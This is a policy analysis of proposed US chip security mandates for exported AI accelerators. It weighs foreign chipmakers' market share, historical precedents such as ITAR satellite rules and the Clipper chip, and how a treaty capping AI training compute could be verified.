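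Rebellions has a more powerful chip, the Rebel-Quad, which combines four dies and performs about as many 8-bit operations as an H100. But the company would have to sell hundreds of thousands of them to make a noticeable difference to a worldwide count. South Korea's own plans show how far away that is. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists a national programme for 260,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 13 times the number of cards FuriosaAI planned to receive this year, and each Blackwell is many times more powerful than a FuriosaAI card.

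SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, might have a better chance because it has much more money. It owns most of Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to other firms. Nvidia licenses them for the CPU that accompanies many of its accelerators. Arm has also invested in Rebellions. SoftBank could in principle combine Arm's engineers with Graphcore's experience with accelerators, though it has also bought Nvidia systems for its own data centres.

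The British chip designer Graphcore shows how hard the market is to enter. Investors valued it at almost $2.8 billion in 2020, but its revenue in 2022 was $2.7 million, and SoftBank reportedly bought it for around $600 million. Graphcore also ended most of its business in China in 2023 and blamed US export controls, which is consistent with the argument that US jurisdiction reaches foreign designers.

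European governments are funding alternatives to US chip designs, but the sums are small for the industry. The EU's supercomputing programme awarded the Dutch company Axelera AI up to €61.6 million to develop a data-centre chip, while a single leading chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to design. SiPearl in France has designed a processor, made by TSMC, for European supercomputers. It is a CPU, so it would work beside accelerators rather than replace them.

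Research papers give a rough idea of which chips early users choose. Air Street Press projects about 49,000 mentions of AI chips in papers in 2026, of which Nvidia accounts for 91%. Huawei's Ascend 910 has 213, Graphcore 40 and Cambricon 33. This measure misses chips that companies use privately, such as Google's TPUs, and Chinese engineers may use Ascend more than they write about it. But researchers can choose any chip they can get, and so far very few have chosen one designed in an allied country.

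### Projecting the foreign share

A projection should start from a foreign total that includes the smaller Chinese designers. ABC News reported that the research firm Bernstein expected Huawei to take about 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8%. If Huawei's half equals 880,000 H100-equivalents, the remaining 42% would equal about 740,000. This is a generous figure for the other Chinese firms, since some of the 42% belongs to AMD and market shares may not match computing power. Allied designers might add 20,000, which would bring the foreign total to about 1.6 million.

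World sales should reach about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 if they have kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year since the last quarter of 2025. Foreign designers would have about 5% of that, and American designers the other 31.4 million. After *t* years,

foreign share = 1.6 × *f*ᵗ ÷ (1.6 × *f*ᵗ + 31.4 × *u*ᵗ)

where *f* is the yearly growth factor for foreign designers and *u* the factor for American ones.

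| | Slow foreign growth | Fast foreign growth |
|---|---|---|
| *f*, foreign designers | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| *u*, American designers | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| **Foreign share in 2028** | **2%** | **9%** |
| **Foreign share in 2030** | **0.7%** | **16%** |
| Foreign output in 2030 (H100-equivalents) | 4.6 million | 31 million |

The slow case assumes that China's stockpile of foreign memory runs out and that domestic HBM does little more than replace it. It also assumes that American output grows as fast as Epoch AI expects Nvidia's to grow, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. At that rate, American output would reach about 600 million in 2030 alone. There may not be enough electricity to run that many, so the 0.7% is probably too low.

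The fast case starts from Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If Huawei gets 60% of China's HBM, the top of that range implies 30 million for all Chinese designers. Reaching that total requires growth of about 2.1 times a year. The fast case also assumes that American growth drops to 1.5 times a year, which shortens the US lead further.

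For the foreign share to reach a third by 2030, foreign designers would have to sell nearly 80 million H100-equivalents that year, even with an American growth factor of 1.5. That is more than four times the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei, and it looks very unlikely without a breakthrough in Chinese memory chips or a long interruption at TSMC. A blockade or earthquake in Taiwan would cut American output far more than Huawei's, but neither of the cases considered here accounts for such an event.

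Even in the fast case, the mandate would remain a strong tool for catching diversion. Suppose Chinese companies exported a tenth of their 31 million chips in 2030, a much larger fraction than today. If 20% of US-designed chips still went abroad, the Chinese exports would make up about 9% of the chips going to countries other than the United States and China. The mandate would cover fewer customers as a result, but those 9% wouldn't be smuggled Nvidia chips that it had failed to catch.

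The last row of the table matters for treaty planning because foreign designers would make millions of H100-equivalents a year even in the slow case, when their share falls below 1%.

### Rivals that depend on allied factories

The two groups of designers also differ in who can influence them. Every company in the table of allied designers needs TSMC or Samsung to make its processors, and those whose processors use HBM also need South Korean memory unless they can get it from Micron. If one of these companies became a serious rival to Nvidia, a US rule aimed at American designers would not cover it, but the governments of Taiwan and South Korea could still influence it through these suppliers.

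To sell a million large accelerators a year, each with eight stacks of HBM, FuriosaAI would need 8 million stacks from SK Hynix and a large share of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. Memory for AI chips is effectively sold out through 2027, so the company would have to reserve both long before it shipped anything. Officials in Seoul and Taipei could therefore learn of the order early enough to set conditions. For example, TSMC could refuse to package an accelerator without a device key.

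TSMC can check that the key is there, but it can't make FuriosaAI write firmware that answers a location check and maintain it for years. Only the South Korean government can readily require that. South Korea would matter even more for Rebellions, because Samsung both makes the processors and supplies the memory, and Taiwan might have no part in the chip. The US government could still threaten Samsung's supply of American equipment, but that would be a disproportionate way to make a friendly country's start-up add a location check.

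An agreement with South Korea would be worth much more if Korean chip design firms grew, but they would grow slowly and visibly enough to leave time to negotiate one. Washington therefore doesn't need to conclude that agreement before starting its own chip security mandate.

China is becoming less dependent on allied suppliers. Huawei once depended on TSMC dies and Samsung memory, and each time it replaces one with a Chinese part, allied governments lose a way to influence the company. CXMT's expansion through 2028 will probably remove much of the influence they still have, except through the allied equipment in Chinese factories.

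### Would the mandate drive buyers away?

The industry's main argument is that a bank or government may prefer a rival's chips, even worse ones, if it thinks US chips might send information to Washington. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued against backdoors and kill switches in an August 2025 post, warning that they would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. If Nvidia lost sales as a result, it would have less to spend on research, and the US lead might shrink faster than projected.

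Huang often points to China as an example. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before US export controls shut it out. Nvidia's collapse there gave Huawei eager customers. But the controls banned the sale of good chips, while a mandate would allow sales with a condition attached. China's experience is therefore much weaker evidence of how buyers would respond if they could get Nvidia's chips but had to accept a location check.

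Supporters of the mandate reply that it could increase sales, because officials can safely license chips to more countries if they can see where the chips are. The Senate bill of May 2025 asked Commerce to recommend ways to relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms.

Events in South-East Asia support both sides to some extent. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported on 26 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping to the region, where the November licence rule had taken effect a week earlier. Nvidia lost those sales, at least for a while, even without a chip security mandate. If a reliable location check persuaded Commerce to grant the licences, Nvidia would gain. But Commerce could impose the check and still refuse the licences, which would give Malaysian buyers another reason to consider Huawei.

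Huawei's limited supply puts a rough ceiling on the sales American designers could lose to it in the near term. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, it would send 88,000 H100-equivalents abroad. American designers will sell about 6.3 million outside the United States this year if 20% of their chips go abroad, so they would lose about 1.4% of those sales. Huawei would also have to turn away Chinese customers who are already waiting. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips at one site, according to The Straits Times.

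Buyers could react in ways this calculation misses, by delaying purchases or by paying European firms to develop chips. These effects would appear slowly, and the first good evidence of them may come from Nvidia's new requirement that foreign neoclouds use its Fleet Intelligence software. If many of these neoclouds switch to other suppliers in 2027, the industry's warning will look much stronger.

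### China's summons over the H20

Beijing reacted before any mandate existed. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had agreed to allow H20 sales again only about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

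Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 had one. Chinese officials still urged companies in August to avoid the chip, especially for government work, Bloomberg reported. The officials could publicly point to a proposal in Congress as a reason to distrust the H20, even though the chip didn't contain the proposed function.

Beijing already wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and ABC News reports that it again favoured domestic suppliers when Trump later agreed to sales of the stronger H200. This suggests that the tracking bill was mostly a convenient argument for Beijing and that Nvidia would have struggled in China even without it. The argument could still persuade neutral buyers, however. If Congress passes the mandate, a Chinese salesman in Egypt will be able to cite an American law on tracking instead of just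 a bill.

In the summons, the regulator mentioned tracking and remote shutdown together, so a mandate should clearly exclude remote shutdown. Doing so, with code that outsiders could inspect, would give buyers outside China less reason to believe the accusation, though it would be unlikely to change Beijing's policy.

### Satellites without American parts

The closest precedent for lost sales is the satellite industry. In the mid-1990s, the US companies Loral and Hughes helped investigate failed launches of American-built satellites on Chinese rockets. Congress feared that their help had improved Chinese missiles. Effective March 1999, it moved commercial communications satellites back onto the State Department's munitions list, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

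The rules also applied to parts, so a French satellite with one controlled American component needed US permission to launch on a Chinese rocket. In practice, the US government refused. Alcatel Space, now part of Thales Alenia Space, therefore designed satellites with no controlled American parts and sold them as "ITAR-free". One of them, Chinasat 6B, launched on a Chinese rocket in 2007.

American companies did lose ground. *The Economist* reported in 2008 that the US share of the satellite market had fallen from 83% in 1999 to 50%. The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade group, measured satellite exports instead and reported that the US share fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

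People still disagree about how much of this the rules caused. The trade group's figures start four years before the rules changed, so they include losses that had other causes. European satellite makers were merging and improving, and the collapse of the telecoms boom around 2001 cut orders everywhere. The market was also small, with around 20 large commercial satellites ordered in a typical year, so four contracts could move a country's share by 20 percentage points.

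Estimates of the money lost vary just as widely. The trade group calculated that US manufacturers lost $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. Space companies surveyed for a 2014 Commerce report attributed roughly $1 billion to $2 billion of lost sales over four years to the controls, or at most $500 million a year. The two figures cover different periods. Both come from companies that wanted looser rules, so even the lower one may be too high. The rules probably did cause losses, but much smaller ones than the fall in market share suggests.

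Leaving out American parts turned out to be harder than it looked, even for Thales Alenia, an experienced satellite manufacturer with European suppliers. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex settled charges that it had exported controlled parts without licences, and some of its parts had gone into satellites that Thales Alenia sold as ITAR-free. Thales Alenia then gave up the product line. Also in 2013, Congress allowed most commercial satellites to return to the Commerce Department's lighter export rules.

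AI chips are like satellites in that a US rule would still apply to the product in friendly countries, and a competitor could advertise that its product is free of the rule. The burden on buyers also matters. Satellite buyers complained about long waits for licences and limits on what engineers could tell them. A mandate that delayed every chip sale by months would probably frustrate buyers in the same way, while a software check that runs in the background might hardly affect them.

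Nvidia's rivals are in a weaker position than Alcatel was, though. Alcatel already made satellites about as good as American ones and could buy most parts in Europe. A buyer who rejects Nvidia today can choose an Ascend chip that is several years behind or an allied chip of which only thousands exist. These alternatives are probably all made with some American equipment, so their makers can't easily avoid US rules as Alcatel intended to.

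### The Clipper chip

Reber's post cited the Clipper chip as a warning. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that secure telephones use this encryption chip, designed by the National Security Agency. It would scramble calls, but the government would keep a way to unscramble them.

Each chip had its own secret key. The government split a copy of each key into two halves and gave them to two federal agencies, an arrangement called key escrow. Every call began with a block of data that identified the chip. Investigators with legal authority could read the block, ask both agencies for their halves and listen to the call.

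In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way around this. The chip validated the identifying block with a check only 16 bits long, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random blocks until one passed, usually in under an hour, and then make encrypted calls that investigators couldn't trace to a key. The flaw didn't expose ordinary users' calls, but it let anyone determined to avoid the system defeat its purpose. A location check needs the same kind of scrutiny, because smugglers will have months to look for a similar flaw.

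The Clipper plan also failed commercially. Customers didn't want a phone that the government could tap when they could buy encryption without that feature, and foreign companies were willing to sell it to them. A 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

Allied governments could have closed that gap by adopting key escrow themselves, and US diplomats spent years asking them to. But the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, declined to endorse it in its 1997 guidelines on encryption, and the European Commission was openly sceptical later that year. With foreign products on sale and few allies willing to restrict them, Washington relaxed most of its export limits on encryption in January 2000.

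A chip mandate has the same central weakness as the Clipper plan, because foreign customers would have to accept a function that serves the US government more than it serves them. Many won't distinguish between a chip that reports its location and one that exposes their data.

The difference in how the two products are made is more important. Encryption is mathematics that a good programmer can turn into software, which anyone can then copy at almost no cost. By 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. A chip like the H100 can't be copied this way. A foreign rival needs large dies, HBM and advanced packaging, and a rival outside China has to get them from a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

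This is why allied refusal damaged key escrow so badly and would do less harm to a chip mandate in its first years. A refusal by France or Germany in the 1990s left hundreds of competing products legal. If South Korea refused to require location checks today, the competing products would be a few tens of thousands of accelerators from Rebellions and FuriosaAI, and most Korean data centres would still buy from Nvidia.

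## Testing the mandate against the needs of a treaty

A treaty that limited AI training would need much more information than export controls do, because it would cover the chips in every member country and what those chips are used for. A US mandate would supply a small part of that information, and a rival government would have reasons to doubt even that part.

### The four jobs of treaty inspectors

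Koopmanschap and Barten list four treaty proposals that would cap the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train one AI model. The caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵.

The cap determines how small a group of chips the inspectors have to worry about. An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a training run typically gets about 40% of that, so

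chips needed = cap ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × seconds of training).

A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so breaking the lowest cap within that time would take about 1,000 H100s, and breaking the highest would take about a million.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking what owners declare from searching for what they don't. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish existing chips from new ones. Together, these distinctions give inspectors four jobs.

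| Job | What a treaty needs | What the Chip Security Act would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Declare existing chips | A list of every large stock, in all member countries | Very little, since it mostly concerns chips exported after the rule |
| Track new chips | A record of each chip from the factory to the data centre | Evidence that exported chips haven't been diverted, and perhaps their location and user |
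| Check what chips are used for | Evidence that known chips aren't doing forbidden training | Nothing |
| Search for hidden chips | Evidence that no large undeclared cluster exists | A lead when an exported chip stops responding |

The mandate does best on tracking, but it tracks only exports. In the middle case for coverage, that limit left about 13% of the world's capacity with a working mechanism after two years. The third row is a bigger gap, because a wider mandate wouldn't fill it. A location check could confirm that 20,000 chips are in the right building in Norway, but not whether they are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one.

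Checking declarations is the easiest job to begin. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that international inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The inspectors would need permission to enter but no new technology. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose comparing such counts with chipmakers' sales records. They expect this census to find most chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own the vast majority. But they concede that a government could press its own companies to falsify their records, and the chips it hid that way are the ones other countries would worry about most.

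### Searching for hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the task most likely to fail as caps get lower. A data centre is detectable mainly by its cooling equipment and electricity use, which stand out less the smaller it is.

| Cap on one training run | H100s needed to break it in a month | Approximate power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|---|
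| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A cooling plant far too big for the building |
| 10²⁷ | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | A huge complex, if the chips are all in one place |

The threshold of about 10 megawatts comes from a single experiment. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images, and it found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But these results also apply only when nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined government might conceal 10,000 H100s or even 100,000, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

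Spreading the work over many sites makes the search harder still. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, even the highest cap does not guarantee that inspectors will have a single conspicuous building to find. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres, partly for this reason and partly because so few factories make the chips.

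Inspectors can use the factories' records to work out how many chips to look for, though not where a hidden cluster is. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from public data that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a serious effort to trace owners, roughly enough to break the highest cap in a month. Reconciling production ledgers from TSMC and the memory makers by counting parts could reduce that figure a lot. Once every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored building, inspectors have to search only for chips made before the treaty.

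A late start would leave more untracked chips to find. If companies worldwide sell about 33 million H100-equivalents this year and 1% disappear from the records, the missing chips would equal about 330,000 H100s, enough to exceed the highest cap in about three months.

Caps will probably have to come down over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a cap that stops dangerous models in 2027 might allow them in 2029. As caps fell, a treaty that began by monitoring conspicuous data centres would depend more and more on production records.

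### Why a rival might not believe the chip

In export control, the chip's designer and the inspecting government are on the same side, and they distrust the chip's owner. Nvidia and the Commerce Department both want accurate information from a processor in Malaysia, so Commerce can rely on Nvidia's firmware. Under a treaty, the designer may be on the owner's side instead of the inspector's. Suppose an American laboratory reports that its 100,000 Nvidia chips did no forbidden training last month, and supports the report with a log signed by the chips. A Chinese inspector has to consider that Nvidia wrote the firmware that produced the log, and that the US government could have ordered Nvidia to make the firmware falsify it.

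Beijing would worry that the feature might reveal more than the treaty requires, such as which models a Chinese company is running on its Nvidia chips. It would also worry that the United States might use the feature to cheat at home, by having American chips send false reports that look genuine. Beijing had already raised fears of this kind over the H20.

Washington would have the same worries about Chinese chips and even less information to assess them. Huawei and SMIC both answer to the Chinese government. American officials know a fair amount about TSMC's production lines but have no comparable access to SMIC's.

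These doubts are very hard to settle by examining a finished chip. Harack and colleagues write that nobody can verify the whole structure of a leading chip after manufacture without destroying it. The design files would help, but they are among the industry's most closely guarded secrets. New security features also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. The team therefore sees no obvious way to make new on-chip features work for a treaty, though it thinks existing ones could be very useful. The main one is confidential computing, which lets the chip's trusted execution environment sign a statement of what code it ran.

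Features with no hidden weakness can also attract suspicion. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the National Security Agency had secretly weakened two US encryption standards, including DES, which dates from the 1970s. The agency did favour a short key for DES, but its unexplained changes to the cipher's internal tables strengthened it against an attack that outsiders discovered only around 1990. If American cryptographers could distrust their own government's tables for more than a decade, Chinese engineers are unlikely to accept an American location check on the Commerce Department's word.

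Aarne and Petrie note that a mechanism used only for one country's export controls doesn't have to satisfy other governments in this way, although openness about what it does would still help. Commerce could therefore build a tool that catches smugglers well but that no treaty partner would accept.

### Open designs, samples and duplicate parts

One remedy is to publish the design. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already develop security circuits that anyone can examine, and an international group could review one of these or design a new one. Each side would have to justify every design choice to the other, which would make it harder to hide a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie expect this to work better for firmware and logic than for tamper-resistant casings, because engineers have better methods for proving that code is correct than for proving that a casing resists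 tampering.

An open design shows what the factory ought to make. To find out whether it did, inspectors could take finished devices at random, test them, and image some of them layer by layer. If they sample a fraction *p* of all devices and *n* devices are compromised,

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie give the example of a sample of one in a thousand devices, which would have a 63% chance of including at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same formula, the chance rises to more than 99% for 5,000 compromised devices and falls to about 10% for 100. These odds are reassuring for a limit on training, since a cheat would need thousands of altered chips. They are much less reassuring for preventing the theft of a powerful model, because one altered device might be enough.

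The cost looks bearable. Nvidia is expected to make about 5.9 million AI chips this year, so a sample of one in a thousand would be 5,900 chips. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $180 million, and inspectors would destroy only some of them. Comparing a scanned chip with its design is a harder problem, which Baker and colleagues list as unsolved research.

Sampling also requires a complete list of chips. A country could cheat by leaving its altered chips off the list, so that inspectors would never sample them. For chips made in Taiwan, packaging and test companies such as TSMC, ASE and KYEC are best placed to supply an independent list.

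If the United States and China can't agree on a design, each could make its own security processor. Aarne and Petrie describe a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a separate security processor sealed in with the AI chip that can report on the chip's work or block forbidden uses. In the duplicate version, an American and a Chinese processor would each check everything, and the device would lock if their results differed. Neither government could use a secret weakness in its own processor without the other processor detecting it. They suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5% of the system to 10%, which wouldn't make the design impractical. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the device as long as they didn't think Washington and Beijing were colluding.

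The security processor can be far simpler than the AI chip, so an older factory could make it, perhaps one in a neutral country with inspectors from both sides. China also has plenty of older factories. But someone still has to attach the processor and seal the casing. Doing this during packaging would require TSMC. Technicians could instead do it later in the data centre, without an allied factory, but by then the owner would have had unsupervised access to the chip.

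### Measuring from outside the chip

Inspectors can avoid much of the trust problem by monitoring the chips from outside. A training run on thousands of chips sends enormous amounts of data between them and uses electricity that a meter can measure. Harack and colleagues think devices to monitor this could take as little as several months of concentrated effort to design, build and deploy, though they say the devices that monitor network traffic need more research.

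In this scheme, a device on the network cable computes a short code from the data that passes through it. The code doesn't reveal the data, and nobody can later produce different data that matches it. The inspectors keep the codes and later choose some moments at random. The operator then sends the original data and software for those moments to a neutral data centre that both countries helped to build and guard. Computers there check that the data matches the codes and whether the work broke the rules. The inspectors learn the result but never see the model.

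Inspectors would also have to check that the declared work accounts for all of the chips' time. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the operator's verified jobs account for 6.5 million, the other 700,000 could supply about 10²⁴ operations. That is enough to break the lowest cap but only a thousandth of the highest, so how serious a 10% gap is would depend on the treaty's cap.

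Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler physical restriction. Technicians could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but they couldn't efficiently share the updates that a large training run requires. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the software.

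The monitoring devices also need protection from tampering, and most of them don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, expect that determined governments could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until there is substantial progress on the open problems. Until then, the researchers would rely more on people, through national intelligence, protected whistleblowing and interviews with staff. These methods can start quickly, but nobody knows how often a frightened or loyal engineer would keep quiet.

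| Remedy | Main weakness | Need for allied factories |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | Doesn't prove what the factory made | None for the review; TSMC or Samsung to build it into leading chips |
| Random sampling | Misses small numbers of altered chips | Packagers and test companies for a complete list |
| Joint or duplicate security processors | Extra cost, and a casing that both sides must trust | None for the processor; TSMC if attached during packaging |
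| Monitors outside the chip | Few exist, and inspectors need access to buildings | None, except perhaps for chips in the neutral data centre |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Depends on what people know and will say | None |

The remedies governments could probably use soonest therefore depend least on allied factories. They work on chips that inspectors have already located. Tracking other chips still depends on TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

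The verification papers rely heavily on that short list of companies. Koopmanschap and Barten consider chip tracking technically feasible because so few factories are involved, and add that governments could halt production as a last resort. But they don't analyze legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Taiwan and South Korea might well refuse to let a treaty between two other governments stop their most valuable industry.

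### What Washington and Beijing have said

There is no treaty on AI training for any of this to verify, but the US and Chinese governments have begun to talk. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Washington meeting they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". The next exchange was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

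CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. China's account went a little further, with Xi telling Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

The leaders differed more plainly in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They still agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The most specific commitment came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the next day that neither side would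 launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how this would work.

Chip security mechanisms would do nothing to verify that promise, because a chip's location doesn't show whether an officer approved a strike. Harack and colleagues rate different kinds of agreement by how well other countries could check them:

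| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The September dialogue belongs in the first row and Bessent's promise in the last. A cap on training belongs in the middle row, where better technology would make the most difference, but the two governments have announced nothing like it.

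Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips and to rented computing power abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. An administration that believes this has less reason to accept limits on its own companies in return for limits on China's. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks both governments may prefer to build trust by starting with easier subjects such as farm trade. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

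### Whether a US mandate could grow into a treaty system

Supporters of a mandate can argue that treaty inspectors would need many of the same tools, so the United States may as well start building them. Harack and colleagues partly support this, listing AI chip tracking among the policies that one country or a small group can begin and others can join later. A working mandate would produce landmark servers, a register of chips, and officials who know what to do when a chip stops responding. Years of attacks by smugglers would also expose weak points that a laboratory test might miss.

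Starting before a treaty would also save time. At the recent pace of growth, a feature that goes into every chip from the start of 2028 would be in about 85% of capacity by the start of 2030, while one added only after a treaty in 2030 wouldn't reach that share until 2032. But the Act covers only exports and may be slow to require stronger hardware, so it wouldn't give a treaty this head start by itself.

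Some of what the mandate built would be hard to reuse for a treaty. Commerce would keep the records confidential under US export law, Nvidia would control the firmware, and the location checks would exist largely to keep chips out of China. A Chinese negotiator would correctly see that system as a tool aimed at China. Governments are also harder to defend against than smugglers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states, and a device key that no reseller in Malaysia could break might still fail against an intelligence agency.

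How well the system could grow depends mostly on details the Act leaves open. Nvidia could publish the code for its location check, as it says it has done for the monitoring agent in Fleet Intelligence, and let outside experts test it. It could issue key certificates that other governments can check without asking Nvidia. Commerce could record serial numbers in a format that TSMC and Samsung also use. These choices would give both sides something to inspect, though they would not make Beijing trust the system. If the mandate ends up as annual letters from cloud companies, a later treaty could reuse almost none of it.

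So "a sufficient start" is a fair description of the mandate for tracking exported chips, and an exaggeration for the other three jobs.

### Whether allied agreement has to come first

The opposing view is that Washington should reach agreement with Taiwan and South Korea before it does anything else, because most of the chip factories are there and inspectors need their production records. Without knowing how many chips the factories made, inspectors can't check a declaration of existing chips, draw a fair sample of new ones or estimate how many are hidden.

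The allies could also help with chips they didn't make. ASML and Tokyo Electron know which machines they sold to Chinese factories, and which of those they still service. Aarne and Petrie propose registering some chipmaking equipment and checking at random that it is where it should be. From the number and type of machines, analysts could estimate the maximum number of chips SMIC could produce and compare that with what Beijing declares. A US mandate on Nvidia's chips would not provide this evidence, though the evidence would become less useful as Chinese companies learned to make their own machines.

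But the records don't have to reach a government today. TSMC's ledger for 2026 will be just as informative in 2030 if somebody has kept it, so an early agreement could require very little, perhaps only that factories preserve records of wafers, memory stacks and finished packages by serial number. That is much easier to accept than sending customer lists to Washington, and it would avoid the most serious loss, the ability to reconstruct the count later.

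Full agreement among the allies would not settle the trust problem either. Chinese officials might see a register kept by the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands as essentially American. They would probably want their own inspectors or a neutral body to check it. Inspections in Taiwan would be especially awkward, because China claims the island and opposes its joining treaties as a state. Inspectors might have to get access to TSMC's records through a contract with the company instead of an agreement with Taiwan's government.

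Allied agreement therefore has to come before a treaty that depends on counting chips, but it doesn't have to come before a US mandate.

### The case for dealing with China directly

A third group would say that Washington is focusing on the wrong partners, because a limit on training would achieve little unless China accepted it too. China had about 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese companies could use all of it for one training run, they would reach even the highest proposed cap in about two weeks. The chips are scattered and already in use, but a tenth of them could reach it in about five months. Although the American lead lets US laboratories train more and larger models, it doesn't put any of these caps out of China's reach.

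A direct deal between the United States and China would also cover a lot with few signatures, since about 82% of the world's AI computing power is in those two countries and their companies design nearly all AI chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow the automated development of AI without naively trusting each other. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could let governments and companies prove they are following rules without exposing their secrets.

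Nuclear arms control offers some precedent. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Other nuclear practices may also carry over. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, with those that AI inspectors might use. Baker and colleagues borrow one of the agency's principles, that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. This would be useful for chips, since a data centre might stop responding because of a fault, bad management or cheating.

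The first stage of a direct deal might need neither a US mandate nor allied agreement. Each country could declare its data centres above 10 megawatts, let the other's inspectors visit some of them, and use its own satellites to look for undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart emphasize that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Such a deal would be crude, and both governments would have to tolerate foreign inspectors near valuable secrets, but it could begin with existing equipment.

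It would become less reliable as the cap fell or as training across many small sites improved. The two governments would then need to know where new chips were going, and neither controls TSMC, SK Hynix or Samsung. Washington could demand the records under US export law, but Beijing would have little reason to believe what Washington passed on. So Taiwan and South Korea would come back into the negotiations, with more bargaining power than before because the treaty would already depend on them.

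Scher and Thiergart also describe a situation in which China's agreement might not matter, at least for a while. If strong export controls preserved the American lead and very strong security kept anyone from stealing American models, the US government could control the most advanced AI development through domestic law alone. With export controls, a later treaty would also need to include fewer governments, because fewer countries would have large stocks of chips. A location mandate would directly support this plan by making smuggling harder.

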